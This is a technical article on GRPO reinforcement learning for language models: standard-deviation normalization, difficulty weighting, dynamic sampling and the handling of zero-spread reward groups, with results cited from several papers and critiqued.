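Even a large gradient in a good direction doesn't guarantee much learning. Wu and colleagues used GRPO to train three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on mixtures of tasks and measured the size of each task's gradient. To keep noise from inflating the measurements, they estimated the gradient separately on two halves of a batch and took the dot product of the two estimates. On average, this equals the squared length of the true gradient.

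In a mixture of four tasks for Qwen2.5-7B, programming problems had squared gradients up to 15 times as large as those of MATH, but their rewards were among the least improved. In a second mixture, simple arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as those of harder mathematics, or gradients up to 5.7 times as long. Yet its reward improved least in the second half of training, when the model already solved nearly all the arithmetic problems.

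Wu and colleagues then sampled tasks with larger gradients more often. If gradient size indicated how much the model could still learn, this should have raised the average accuracy.

| Model | Four mixed tasks, equal sampling | Four mixed tasks, by gradient | Mathematics, equal sampling | Mathematics, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
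| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

The average fell in five of the six comparisons, although some of the differences are small enough to be chance.

Within a task, larger advantages came with larger gradients, as the identity suggests. This pattern did not hold across tasks, because the same advantages can multiply score vectors of very different lengths. The curvature of the objective also differs between tasks, so the task with the larger gradient can be the one closer to its maximum. A group's spread is therefore a better guide for choosing among prompts of one kind than for dividing training time between mathematics and programming.

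Even on a single task, the size of the average update can be a poor guide to how much a model learns. Nie and colleagues compared methods on GSM8K with groups of four. At a success rate of 25%, the average update was 1.43 times $\nabla p$ for GRPO and 1.02 times $\nabla p$ for a method that also updates on zero-spread groups. After 200 steps, the method with the smaller average update reached 45.9% accuracy, compared with 28.4% for GRPO and 25.5% before training. Doubling GRPO's group size to eight then raised its accuracy to 81.7%, although the formula predicts an average update only about a third larger at a 25% success rate, and at most about 65% larger when right answers are very rare.

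Nie and colleagues attribute these differences to the groups from which GRPO learns nothing. But the average update already includes those groups as zeros, so they alone can't explain why a method with a smaller average update learned more.

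## Dividing by the standard deviation: effects, case for and case against

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so its average update is the gradient of the success rate, $\nabla p$, times a factor that depends on $p$. There are reasonable arguments for and against this division, and experiments with language models have given mixed results.

### What the division optimizes

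In a large group of right and wrong answers, the standard deviation is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. GRPO's average first update on a prompt is then

$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt p\,\big)$$

because the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng (2025), in *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization*, conclude that GRPO climbs the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ over the training prompts, while subtracting the mean without dividing climbs the average of $p$ itself. Their result leaves out clipping and the KL penalty.

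Both objectives are highest when the policy answers every prompt correctly, but they value partial progress differently.

| Change in success rate | Gain in $p$ | Gain in $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% to 5% | 0.05 | 0.451 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.05 | 0.192 |
| 50% to 55% | 0.05 | 0.100 |
| 90% to 95% | 0.05 | 0.192 |
| 95% to 100% | 0.05 | 0.451 |

The difference matters when an update improves the model on one prompt but makes it worse on another, which can happen because all prompts share the model's parameters. Suppose an update would raise one prompt's success rate from 5% to 10% and lower another's from 50% to 43%. It would lower the average success rate, which RLOO maximizes, by one percentage point. But it would raise the arcsine objective, which GRPO maximizes, because the first prompt's term would rise by 0.192 and the second's would fall by only 0.140.

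The share of right answers in a sample varies more from sample to sample when $p$ is near 0.5 than when it is near 0 or 1. Statisticians have long used the arcsine formula to transform this share so that its variance is about the same at every $p$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues leave open whether this property makes training more stable.

### Extra weight, but still smaller updates

The factor $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 4.6 at 5% or 95%. It multiplies $\nabla p$, which usually shrinks toward the extremes, so GRPO's largest updates are not necessarily on very hard and very easy prompts. In the toy policy with one logit per prompt, for example, $\nabla p$ equals $p(1-p)$.

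| Success rate | Update without division | Factor from division | Update with division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.50 |
| 20% or 80% | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 5% or 95% | 0.048 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| 1% or 99% | 0.0099 | 10.1 | 0.10 |

Without the division, a prompt with a 5% success rate gets an update 19% as large as one with a 50% success rate. With the division, the update is 44% as large. The division narrows the gap, but a group split evenly between successes and failures still gets the largest weight, including in a language model.

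In small groups the effect is weaker than the arcsine formula suggests. A group of eight with both right and wrong answers has a standard deviation between 0.33 and 0.5, so the division multiplies its advantages by between 2 and 3. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (Ge, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the division can change the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of at most 1.5. The limit is about 2 for groups of 16 and 4 for groups of 64.

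Including groups whose rewards are all equal, GRPO's average factor for groups of eight is 1.9 at a success rate of 50% and 2.5 at 5%. However hard or easy the prompt is, this average never exceeds $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is about 2.6 for groups of eight.

Bay and Yearick estimated this effect on the Big-Math problems by treating each problem as a separate one-parameter policy. With large groups, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% account for 13.9% of the total update without the division and 24.7% with it. In their simulated training run with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

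### The case against: difficulty bias

Liu and colleagues, who proposed Dr. GRPO, call the extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. They note that reinforcement learning programs often normalize advantages, but usually over a whole batch, which scales every question by the same factor. They also derived the gradient of the average reward with the group mean as the baseline, and it does not include the standard deviation. GRPO therefore follows the wrong gradient if the goal is to maximize the average success rate.

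The Dr. GRPO experiments provide little evidence about whether dividing by the standard deviation does harm, because Dr. GRPO also drops the division by response length. Its main benefit, shorter wrong answers, probably doesn't come from removing the standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation scales every advantage in a group by the same factor, so it cannot favor a long answer over a short one to the same question.

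Liu and colleagues also used Dr. GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder MATH questions. After 27 hours of training on eight A100 GPUs, the model solved 43.3% of the AIME 2024 competition problems, the best result for a model of its size at the time. This shows that training can work well without dividing by the standard deviation, but not that leaving out that step improved the score.

Another argument against the division is that groups with very few right or very few wrong answers give a noisier signal. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien et al., 2026) estimates that the variance of the difference between right and wrong answers is proportional to $1/\big(G\,p(1-p)\big)$. The usual way to combine measurements of unequal precision is to weight each by the inverse of its variance, which gives each prompt a weight of $p(1-p)$, the same as without the division. GRPO's weight of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$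 gives too much influence to the noisiest groups.

This argument assumes that the difference between right and wrong answers is equally informative at every success rate. If a model has more to learn from hard prompts, extra weight on them may be worth the noise. But that would not justify the extra weight GRPO also gives to prompts the policy almost always solves.

### The case for: a step size for each prompt

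Gradient ascent relies on the slope at the current parameters, but the slope changes as the parameters move. The faster it changes, the shorter a step must be to reliably improve the objective. A standard step size is $1/L$, where $L$ is the largest curvature (the rate at which the slope changes). Ge and colleagues argue that the variance of a prompt's rewards indicates the curvature of its success rate, so dividing by the standard deviation gives each prompt a suitable step size.

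The proof uses a simplified policy in which each response has a fixed feature vector $x$ and a probability proportional to $e^{x\cdot\theta}$, and each prompt has exactly one correct response. At the current parameters, the curvature of the success rate $p$ is at most $4X^2p(1-p)$, where $X$ measures the size of the features. The success rate can change during a step, so the bound also has to hold at nearby parameters. Within a suitable distance, the curvature is at most $2.5X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The safe step size is therefore inversely proportional to the standard deviation, which matches GRPO's division, whereas the first bound alone would suggest dividing by the variance.

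An upper bound on the curvature can be far from the actual curvature. In the toy policy with one logit, the curvature is $p(1-p)(1-2p)$. This is zero at $p=0.5$, where the bound is largest.

To compare training speeds, Ge and colleagues also assume that gradients are exact and that different prompts have orthogonal features, so an update on one prompt doesn't affect the others. GRPO then has a better convergence guarantee than the plain policy gradient if the standard deviation of rewards, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. If the policy had a 50% success rate on every prompt, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and GRPO's guarantee would be worse. The average falls below 0.4 when many prompts are very easy or very hard. A better guarantee does not prove faster training, so the case for dividing by the standard deviation depends on experiments.

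#### Tests on language models

Ge and colleagues first checked their assumptions on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. They used Fisher information, which measures how sensitive the model's response probabilities are to its parameters, as a stand-in for curvature. Fisher information correlated with reward variance at 0.41 when they measured both at the same point in training, and hardly at all when they measured them at different points. The gradients of different prompts were nearly orthogonal at first but became less so during training.

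They then trained this model on GSM8K with groups of eight responses. All three methods subtracted the group's mean reward and differed only in what they divided by. All three used the learning rate that worked best without division, so a poor learning rate can't explain why the method without division scored lower. The table shows the final accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs.

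| Divide by | Easier GSM8K | Harder GSM8K | MATH level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's standard deviation | 97.2 ± 0.4 | 87.1 ± 1.2 | 58.3 ± 0.9 |
| Batch's standard deviation | 96.1 ± 0.5 | 85.3 ± 1.3 | 55.7 ± 1.1 |
| Nothing | 95.1 ± 0.6 | 84.2 ± 1.5 | 54.1 ± 1.3 |

The most direct evidence for the division is a comparison in which dividing by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points over no division. On the harder GSM8K questions, the methods performed alike for the first 100 steps, then GRPO's lead grew to about 7 points by step 300 and narrowed to about 3 by the end. GRPO's lead over division by the batch's standard deviation is smaller, and on the harder questions it could be due to chance.

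The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B were mixed. With one run per method, trained on the harder MATH questions, GRPO scored about 6 points higher than training without division on AMC, a small set of competition problems. With three runs trained on questions of all levels, accuracy on the training prompts was 85.9% when dividing by the group's standard deviation, 85.4% when dividing by the batch's and 86.1% without division. These differences were well within the variation between runs.

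Ge and colleagues attribute this to the range of question difficulty. The 7B model solved 68% of the questions in the second set before training, so few prompts produced mixed groups, and those that did had similar success rates. The division therefore had little to adjust. The explanation is plausible, but the contrast between the two sets rests partly on the single run with the harder questions.

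In the same three-run comparison, a variant called IS-GRPO reached 87.1%. It samples prompts in proportion to a running estimate of their reward standard deviation, then divides by the group's standard deviation as GRPO normally does. A prompt with half the standard deviation is sampled half as often, but the division scales up its advantages twice as much. These effects cancel, so in theory the average update follows the gradient of the average success rate, without a difficulty bias. The small gain probably comes from spending fewer samples on prompts the model already solves.

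#### The simulated run

The effect was larger in Bay and Yearick's simulation. After 150 steps, the quarter of prompts that were hardest at the start reached an average success rate of 0.99 with the division and 0.88 without it.

Each prompt in this simulation had its own parameter, unlike in a language model, so extra progress on hard prompts did not reduce progress on others. The division also makes every update larger. At a group size of eight, it multiplies the average update by 2.1 for prompts with a 50% success rate and by up to 3.0 for the hardest ones. If both methods used the same learning rate, much of the gap between them may come from larger updates overall, which a higher learning rate could produce without the division.

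### Dividing by the batch's standard deviation

A program can compute the mean and standard deviation over either the group or the whole batch. Suppose a batch contains two groups of eight answers, one with four right and the other with one right. The table gives the advantages of right and wrong answers in each group.

| Mean | Divide by | Four of eight right | One of eight right |
|---|---|---|---|
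| Group | Nothing | 0.50 and −0.50 | 0.88 and −0.13 |
| Group | Group's standard deviation | 1.00 and −1.00 | 2.65 and −0.38 |
| Group | Batch's standard deviation | 1.08 and −1.08 | 1.89 and −0.27 |
| Batch | Batch's standard deviation | 1.48 and −0.67 | 1.48 and −0.67 |

After subtracting the group's mean reward, dividing by the batch's standard deviation preserves the relative weights of prompts, as it does in PPO, and so avoids the difficulty bias.

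Using the batch's mean as well gives every correct answer the same advantage, whatever the prompt. The baseline is then too high for hard prompts and too low for easy ones, which makes the gradient noisier. Even a group in which every answer is wrong gets non-zero advantages.

*Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared such choices on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, using 128 prompts per batch with eight responses each and testing on six sets of mathematics problems. In one experiment, removing the standard deviation from batch-level normalization made training on easy questions more stable and improved accuracy, but made little difference on hard ones. On easy questions, the model's answers were soon almost all correct, so the standard deviation of the batch's rewards became very small and dividing by it greatly enlarged the updates.

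This result does not transfer directly to GRPO, which divides by each group's standard deviation instead of the batch's. If 99% of the answers in a batch are right, dividing by the batch's standard deviation multiplies the advantages by 10. Dividing by the group's standard deviation multiplies them by at most 3 in a group of eight with both right and wrong answers.

In a second experiment, *Tricks or Traps* subtracted the group's mean and divided by either the group's or the batch's standard deviation. The batch's worked better for the base versions of both models. The paper attributes this to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation can make gradients smaller only while roughly 12% to 88% of the batch's answers are right. Outside this range, the batch's standard deviation is smaller than that of any group of eight with both right and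 wrong answers, so dividing by it gives larger advantages.

The second experiment contradicts Ge and colleagues' results for the 1.5B model, which did better with the group's standard deviation. The two studies used different models, training questions and tests, so it isn't clear which of these caused the disagreement. Neither found a large enough difference to settle the choice for other models.

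### Other weightings

The standard deviation is only one of many possible weights. Suppose a method multiplies the difference between the average score vectors of right and wrong answers by some function $w(p)$. Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, with large groups, it climbs an objective $F(p)$ whose derivative is

$$F'(p)=\frac{w(p)}{p(1-p)}$$

A developer can therefore choose an objective first and work out the advantages from it. The last two columns of the table show how much a small rise in success rate from 5% or from 95% increases each objective, compared with the same rise from 50%.

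| Method | Weight $w(p)$ | Objective $F(p)$ | At 5% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean subtraction only | $p(1-p)$ | $p$ | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Skew-R | $(1-p)\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | $\arcsin\sqrt p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ | 4.4 | 0.23 |
| MaxRL | $1-p$ | $\log p$ | 10 | 0.53 |
| Power, $\alpha=2$ | $p(1-p)^2$ | $p-p^2/2$ | 1.9 | 0.1 |

GRPO is the only one of these that gives extra weight to nearly solved prompts. If the division is meant to help with hard prompts, the last three methods do this without emphasizing easy ones. Skew-R multiplies GRPO's advantages by the share of wrong answers in the group, which Thrampoulidis and colleagues consider effectively equivalent to the prioritized sampling used to train Kimi 1.5. MaxRL divides by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation.

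The power method of Decugis and colleagues uses a weight proportional to $p(1-p)^\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$, this is mean subtraction. At $\alpha=2$, the objective is half the probability, $1-(1-p)^2$, that at least one of two attempts is right. A higher $\alpha$ corresponds to more attempts and puts more emphasis on hard prompts.

#### Tests of difficulty and sign

Decugis and colleagues point out that new weightings often change which prompts count most, the balance between rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones, and the overall size of the updates, all at the same time. To separate these effects, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and a 32-billion-parameter code model on 25,000 competitive programming problems, and tested them on new programming problems and on AIME.

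The version of GRPO that they analyze and use as a baseline subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Their experiments therefore show the effects of other changes in weight, but don't directly test GRPO's division.

Weights that peaked at success rates between 30% and 50% worked best, both for accuracy on one attempt and for the chance of solving a problem in 100 attempts. The 7B model benefited from $\alpha=2$, whose weight peaks at a success rate of 33%, while $\alpha=1$ suited the 32B model better. The researchers suggest that smaller models have more to learn from hard problems. A strong focus on hard problems also becomes less useful as training progresses, because fewer problems remain hard.

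*Don't Let Gains FADE* tested the balance of rewards and penalties by changing only the weight on wrong answers. Weakening the penalties made the model's output less varied. Strengthening them sped up early learning, but the reward later declined and the model solved fewer problems when given 100 attempts at each. With stronger penalties, the changes to the model's parameters were also concentrated in its output layer and mostly followed a single direction, which may have limited what else it could learn. The paper's ICML 2026 abstract summarizes the tradeoff as greater diversity with symmetric weights and faster learning with asymmetric ones. GRPO weights rewards and penalties symmetrically whether or not it divides by the standard deviation.

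No fixed weighting was best throughout training, so Decugis and colleagues built FADE, which changes the weighting as training proceeds. It starts with $\alpha$ as high as 3 and lowers it toward 1 as the average success rate rises. It also strengthens the penalties on wrong answers once the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, falls below a target. With FADE, the 7B model reached its peak single-attempt accuracy 20,000 steps earlier than with the best fixed weighting, and the 32B model 2,000 steps earlier.

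## Prompts whose responses all earn the same reward

The advantages in a zero-spread group are all zero, so weighting them has no effect. These groups tend to become more common as training continues. Developers can discard them, find another way to learn from them, or try to avoid generating them.

### Why they accumulate

A policy fails many prompts on every attempt early in training and solves many of them on every attempt later. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) reports that in two training runs with Qwen3 models, between about 30% and 99% of the prompts in a batch had responses that all earned the same reward.

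Much of the growth in the share of prompts whose responses all earn the same reward comes from the policy getting more answers right. As its success rate on a prompt rises from 90% to 99%, the chance that all 16 responses in a group are correct rises from 19% to 85%. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO run on MATH problems, with groups of eight, in which the share was 53.6% early in training, 61.0% in the middle and 61.8% late. *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that the share reached 100% in a 500-step run on questions about driving scenes.

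Responses to the same prompt also become more alike during training. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) found that the policy's entropy under GRPO fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero within 50 steps. *What Broke & Why* describes falling entropy and vanishing reward spread as a single failure measured in two ways. They often occur together, but a policy can word its solutions in many ways and still be right every time, which leaves no spread in the rewards. Lower entropy removes the spread only if it moves the success rates on individual prompts toward 0 or 1, which can happen even while the average across prompts stays the same.

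It helps to log all-right and all-wrong groups separately, because the first often mean that the policy has mastered a prompt and the second that it is stuck. Supervised fine-tuning can help a stuck policy improve, but too much of it can cause a policy to get stuck. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) compared Qwen models after 1.0 and 5.8 epochs of fine-tuning. The model trained for 5.8 epochs started GRPO with much lower entropy, and GRPO widened the gap. Its responses to a prompt became nearly identical, and most of its groups were entirely wrong.

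### What they do to a batch

Generating a group with no reward spread takes as much compute as generating any other group. If 60% of the groups in a batch of 512 have no spread, only about 205 prompts contribute to the reward gradient. Compared with a batch of 512 similar mixed groups, the average gradient is 40% as long and its signal-to-noise ratio is 63% as high, because that ratio grows with the square root of the number of contributing groups. Adam can rescale the gradient to make up for the lost length, but rescaling doesn't improve the ratio. A KL penalty in the loss still acts on every group, so it becomes 2.5 times as strong relative to the rewards.

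This loss of signal affects some prompts more than others. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often prompts contributed to GRPO updates with groups of eight. Slow-learning prompts contributed on 2.14 steps per run, and easy ones on 5.26. Dividing by the standard deviation offset little of this difference, because it scaled up the slow prompts' advantages by only 17% more than the easy prompts'. But a lack of updates does not fully explain slow learning, since 22% of the slow prompts contributed at least as often as the average prompt that the model learned normally.

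Prompts whose responses all earn the same reward are also more common in some tasks than in others. Suppose two tasks each supply half the prompts, and the responses earn different rewards in 80% of the first task's groups but only 20% of the second's. The first task then supplies 80% of the groups that provide a learning signal. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) notes that a task's effective share, measured this way, can rise and then fall while its share of the prompts stays fixed.

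### Discarding groups and sampling more prompts

*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known remedy, dynamic sampling. The program generates a group of responses to each prompt in a batch, keeps only the groups that contain both right and wrong answers, and samples more prompts until these mixed groups fill the batch.

The team trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 mathematics problems with whole-number answers, using 512 prompts per batch, 16 responses per prompt and no KL penalty. They started from ordinary GRPO and added one technique at a time.

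| Version | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring responses that hit the length limit | 36% |
| + asymmetric clipping | 38% |
| + gradual penalty for overlong responses | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, but the team added the techniques in only one order. The 8 points measure its effect on a system that already had the others, and a different order might divide the 20 points differently. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 8 points amount to 2.4 problems. The team averaged 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces the effect of chance in individual answers but not the variation between training runs.

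The amount of extra generation depends on how many groups lack spread. If 60% do, the program must generate 2.5 groups for each one it keeps, and if 90% do, ten. *DAPO* reports that total training time hardly changed, because the slowest responses determine how long generation takes and the policy needed fewer updates. The argument about slow responses works best when the hardware has spare capacity. Jiang and colleagues found that beyond a certain batch size, generation time grows roughly in proportion to the number of responses.

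Le and colleagues compared dynamic sampling with GRPO twice, once with the same number of responses and once with the same number of updates. They also tested GRESO, which is designed to skip prompts whose rewards recently had no spread, and their own method, RL-ZVP, which trains on zero-spread groups. The table gives accuracy averaged over six mathematics tests.

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
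|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Dynamic sampling, same responses | 30.6% | 35.1% |
| Dynamic sampling, same updates | 32.9% | 49.6% |
| GRESO, same responses | 29.6% | 35.9% |
| GRESO, same updates | 32.4% | 49.0% |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 55.1% |

Dynamic sampling did not beat GRPO on the larger model, even with three to five times as many responses. With the same number of responses it did far worse, though probably not because it lost information, since both methods get about the same number of mixed groups from the same number of responses. Dynamic sampling uses those groups in a third to a fifth as many updates. Each update is less noisy, so a higher learning rate might have closed much of the gap.

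*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) also found that dynamic sampling required more computation without improving accuracy. Its explanation is wrong because it assumes that the method can remove the right answers to a prompt and leave the wrong ones. Dynamic sampling keeps or discards the whole group of answers to a prompt.

### Asymmetric clipping

DAPO raises the clip's upper limit from 20% to 28%, which is meant to keep responses varied. The limit is proportional to a token's starting probability, so unlikely tokens, which might start a new line of reasoning, gain probability slowly. If each batch raised a token's probability to the limit, going from 0.01 to 0.1 would take 10 batches instead of 13. The lower limit stays at 20%, because a looser one would let updates push tokens' probabilities toward zero.

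In the DAPO experiments, this change kept entropy higher, and accuracy rose by 2 points. Like any clip, it has an effect only if the program makes several updates per batch. Entropy also falls for reasons other than clipping. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse*, it fell about as fast with strictly on-policy training, where the clip has no effect.

### Replacing a prompt or redrawing its responses

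Filtering out zero-spread groups might seem to change which prompts count most. Whether it does depends on what the program puts in their place. The probability that a group is mixed is

$$m(p)=1-p^G-(1-p)^G$$

Let $\mathbb{E}[\hat g]$ be a prompt's average update under ordinary sampling, where groups with zero reward spread count as zero updates. The average over its mixed groups alone is then $\mathbb{E}[\hat g]/m(p)$.

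DAPO replaces a discarded prompt with another random one. A hard prompt makes larger updates when it gets into the batch, but it gets in less often, with a frequency proportional to $m(p)$. The two effects cancel:

$$m(p)\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat g]}{m(p)}=\mathbb{E}[\hat g]$$

Every prompt's contribution grows by the same factor, one over the average of $m(p)$ across prompts, so their relative weights do not change.

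A program could instead keep the prompt and redraw its whole group until the group is mixed. Every prompt then appears in the batch equally often, and its average update is $\mathbb{E}[\hat g]/m(p)$. The table shows the factor that multiplies $\nabla p$ for groups of eight, relative to a prompt with a 50% success rate.

| Success rate | Chance of a mixed group | RLOO, replace | RLOO, redraw | GRPO, replace | GRPO, redraw |
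|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 20% or 80% | 83% | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| 5% or 95% | 34% | 1 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 3.9 |
| 1% or 99% | 8% | 1 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 18 |

Redrawing therefore changes the objective. For RLOO with two responses per group, the average update becomes $\nabla p/\big(2p(1-p)\big)$, the gradient of half the log odds, $\tfrac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This objective gives extra weight to nearly mastered prompts as well as to very hard ones. Redrawing can also require many extra responses, since a prompt with a success rate of 1% or 99% needs an average of 13 groups of eight to produce one with mixed rewards.

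### Is the group mean biased?

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that, in groups with both correct and incorrect responses, the mean reward is on average higher than the prompt's true success rate when that rate is below 50%, and lower when it is above 50%. They conclude that a policy learns too little from hard prompts.

The theorem is correct, but it does not support that conclusion. Suppose a prompt has a 5% success rate, and advantages are computed in groups of eight by subtracting the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In groups with both right and wrong answers, an average of 14.9% of the answers are right. Relative to the true success rate, a right answer should get an advantage of 0.95 and a wrong one −0.05.

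| | Against the true success rate | Average in mixed groups | Chance of being in a mixed group | Average over all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.95 | 0.83 | almost 100% | 0.83 |
| Wrong answer | −0.05 | −0.145 | 30% | −0.044 |

Both figures in the last column are 7/8 of those in the first. This is the factor $(G-1)/G$ from subtracting the group mean, and it is the same for easy and hard prompts. Wrong answers get too large a penalty in mixed groups, but they get zero in all-wrong groups, which exactly offsets the excess. Yang, Chen and colleagues say they do not claim the group mean is biased over all groups.

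Replacing discarded prompts, as DAPO does, preserves this balance. Redrawing a prompt's responses upsets it by giving hard prompts more weight than the average success rate does, whereas the paper warns about neglecting them.

The paper's remedy compares each group's success rate with a running estimate of the policy's overall success rate. On harder prompts, it strengthens the rewards for right answers and weakens the penalties for wrong ones. On easier prompts, it does the reverse. If the running estimate is 50% and one answer in eight is right, the remedy multiplies the right answer's advantage by 1.45 and the wrong answers' advantages by 0.69, apart from a constant factor. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose by 0.9 to 2.9 points in all nine combinations of model and algorithm. These gains are worthwhile, but the change in weighting explains them better than the correction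 of a bias does.

In *Learning from Hard Prompts*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) make a related argument against dynamic sampling. They calculate that filtering multiplies the average advantage of right answers by $1/(1-p^{G-1})$ and that of wrong answers by $1/\big(1-(1-p)^{G-1}\big)$. At $p=0.1$ and $G=8$, these factors are 1.00 and 1.92, so filtering seems to emphasize penalties on hard prompts. But filtering also leaves fewer wrong answers to penalize, since each factor is one over the probability that such an answer ends up in a mixed group. Advantages add up to zero in every mixed group, so the total weight on right answers always equals the total weight on wrong ones.

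Their method doubles the advantages of right answers in groups where fewer than half are right. It beat GRPO, DAPO and GSPO by about 5 points on average with both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and raised the chance of solving a problem within several attempts. This suggests that extra weight on rare right answers can help, even though dynamic sampling does not suppress them.

### Learning from groups without spread

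Some methods assign advantages to zero-spread groups instead of discarding them. The simplest replaces the group mean with a fixed reference. Nie and colleagues give every right answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer −1, regardless of the group's other answers. This advantage equals $2(r - 0.5)$, where $r$ is the reward and 0.5 is a constant baseline, so the average update is $2\nabla p$, which still points in the correct direction.

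*Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes AVSPO, which adds made-up rewards to a zero-spread group before computing its mean and standard deviation. These virtual rewards are below 1 if all the answers are right and slightly above 0 if all are wrong. Suppose AVSPO adds four virtual rewards to a group of eight answers. If all eight are right, the virtual rewards are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and each real answer's advantage is 0.62. If all eight are wrong, the virtual rewards are 0.1, 0.075, 0.05 and 0.025, and each real answer's advantage is −0.62. The advantages are the same size because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the scale of the virtual rewards. AVSPO therefore acts much like a fixed reference, but only on zero-spread groups and only when they make up a large enough share of the batch.

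RL-ZVP varies the advantage from token to token. With $H_t$ for the entropy of the policy's next-token distribution at position $t$, and $\alpha$ for a constant, the advantages in a zero-spread group are

$$A_t=\alpha H_t\ \text{ if all are right},\qquad A_t=-\alpha\big(\max_k H_k-H_t\big)\ \text{ if all are wrong}$$

The aim is to reinforce the decisive steps of correct solutions and soften the penalty on uncertain steps in wrong ones, so that the policy can still try other continuations from those uncertain steps. If three tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, their advantages are $0.1\alpha$, $0.5\alpha$ and $2\alpha$ when all responses in the group are correct, and $-1.9\alpha$, $-1.5\alpha$ and 0 when all are wrong.

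#### How much signal these groups contain

Suppose a method gives each answer an advantage of $a$ in all-right groups and $-a$ in all-wrong ones. Averaged over all the groups a prompt can produce, this adds

$$a\,\big(p^{G-1}+(1-p)^{G-1}\big)\,\nabla p$$

to the update. Nie and colleagues prove the all-wrong part and show that it raises the chance that at least one of $G$ answers is right. Zero-spread groups therefore do contain a valid signal: making typical wrong answers less likely leaves more probability for everything else, including right answers.

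The signal that AVSPO adds is weak compared with the noise it adds. At a success rate of 1% and with groups of eight, GRPO's average update is $2.61\,\nabla p$. AVSPO with four virtual rewards adds $0.58\,\nabla p$, an increase of 22%. But the 92% of groups that previously added no noise now add some. If the errors in the score vectors are independent, as assumed earlier, the noise grows by a factor of 2.4, and the signal-to-noise ratio falls by about half. If the policy cannot solve the prompt, $\nabla p$ is zero and the update is pure noise. PPO has the same problem when its critic predicts a 50% chance of success on a prompt that the policy always fails.

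When the policy always solves a prompt, RL-ZVP's updates cancel on average, because $H_t$ depends only on the text before the token and so acts like a permissible baseline. The updates do not cancel when the policy never solves the prompt, because the maximum entropy depends on the whole response. Leaving aside the division by response length, the average update then favors responses whose most uncertain token is less uncertain, which works against the exploration that RL-ZVP is supposed to encourage.

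#### What the experiments show

Despite these objections, all of these methods have beaten GRPO in some experiments. The most striking result is from Nie and colleagues' experiment on GSM8K. With groups of four, the fixed reference averaged 73.8% accuracy and GRPO 28.4%, over seven runs each. The worst run with the fixed reference scored 34 points higher than GRPO's best. With groups of eight, the gap shrank to 4.1 points (85.8% against 81.7%).

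Much of the 45-point gap probably has little to do with mathematical ability. The untrained model scored 25.5% on the main test but 81.4% when Nie and colleagues sampled answers to 200 of the questions with a limit of 512 tokens. The limit during training was 256 tokens. Answers that didn't finish within the token limit or use the expected format could explain the difference. In the sampled test, GRPO scored 85.3% and the fixed reference 93.2%, a gap of about 8 points. The advantage did not carry over to MATH-500, where the fixed reference averaged 29.3% with groups of eight and GRPO averaged 32.3%. GRPO's three runs ranged from 21.4% to 43.4%.

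AVSPO improved accuracy by 4 to 6 points on models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The rate of advantage collapse, the share of groups whose rewards have almost no spread, was 28–45% under GRPO and 11–18% under AVSPO. Virtual rewards create spread by design, so the accuracy gains are better evidence that AVSPO helps. Across 245 settings, the collapse rate early in training explained 62% of the variation in final MATH-500 accuracy. But the settings differed in model size, problem difficulty and group size, which can affect both the collapse rate and accuracy, so the correlation doesn't show how much lowering the rate would improve accuracy.

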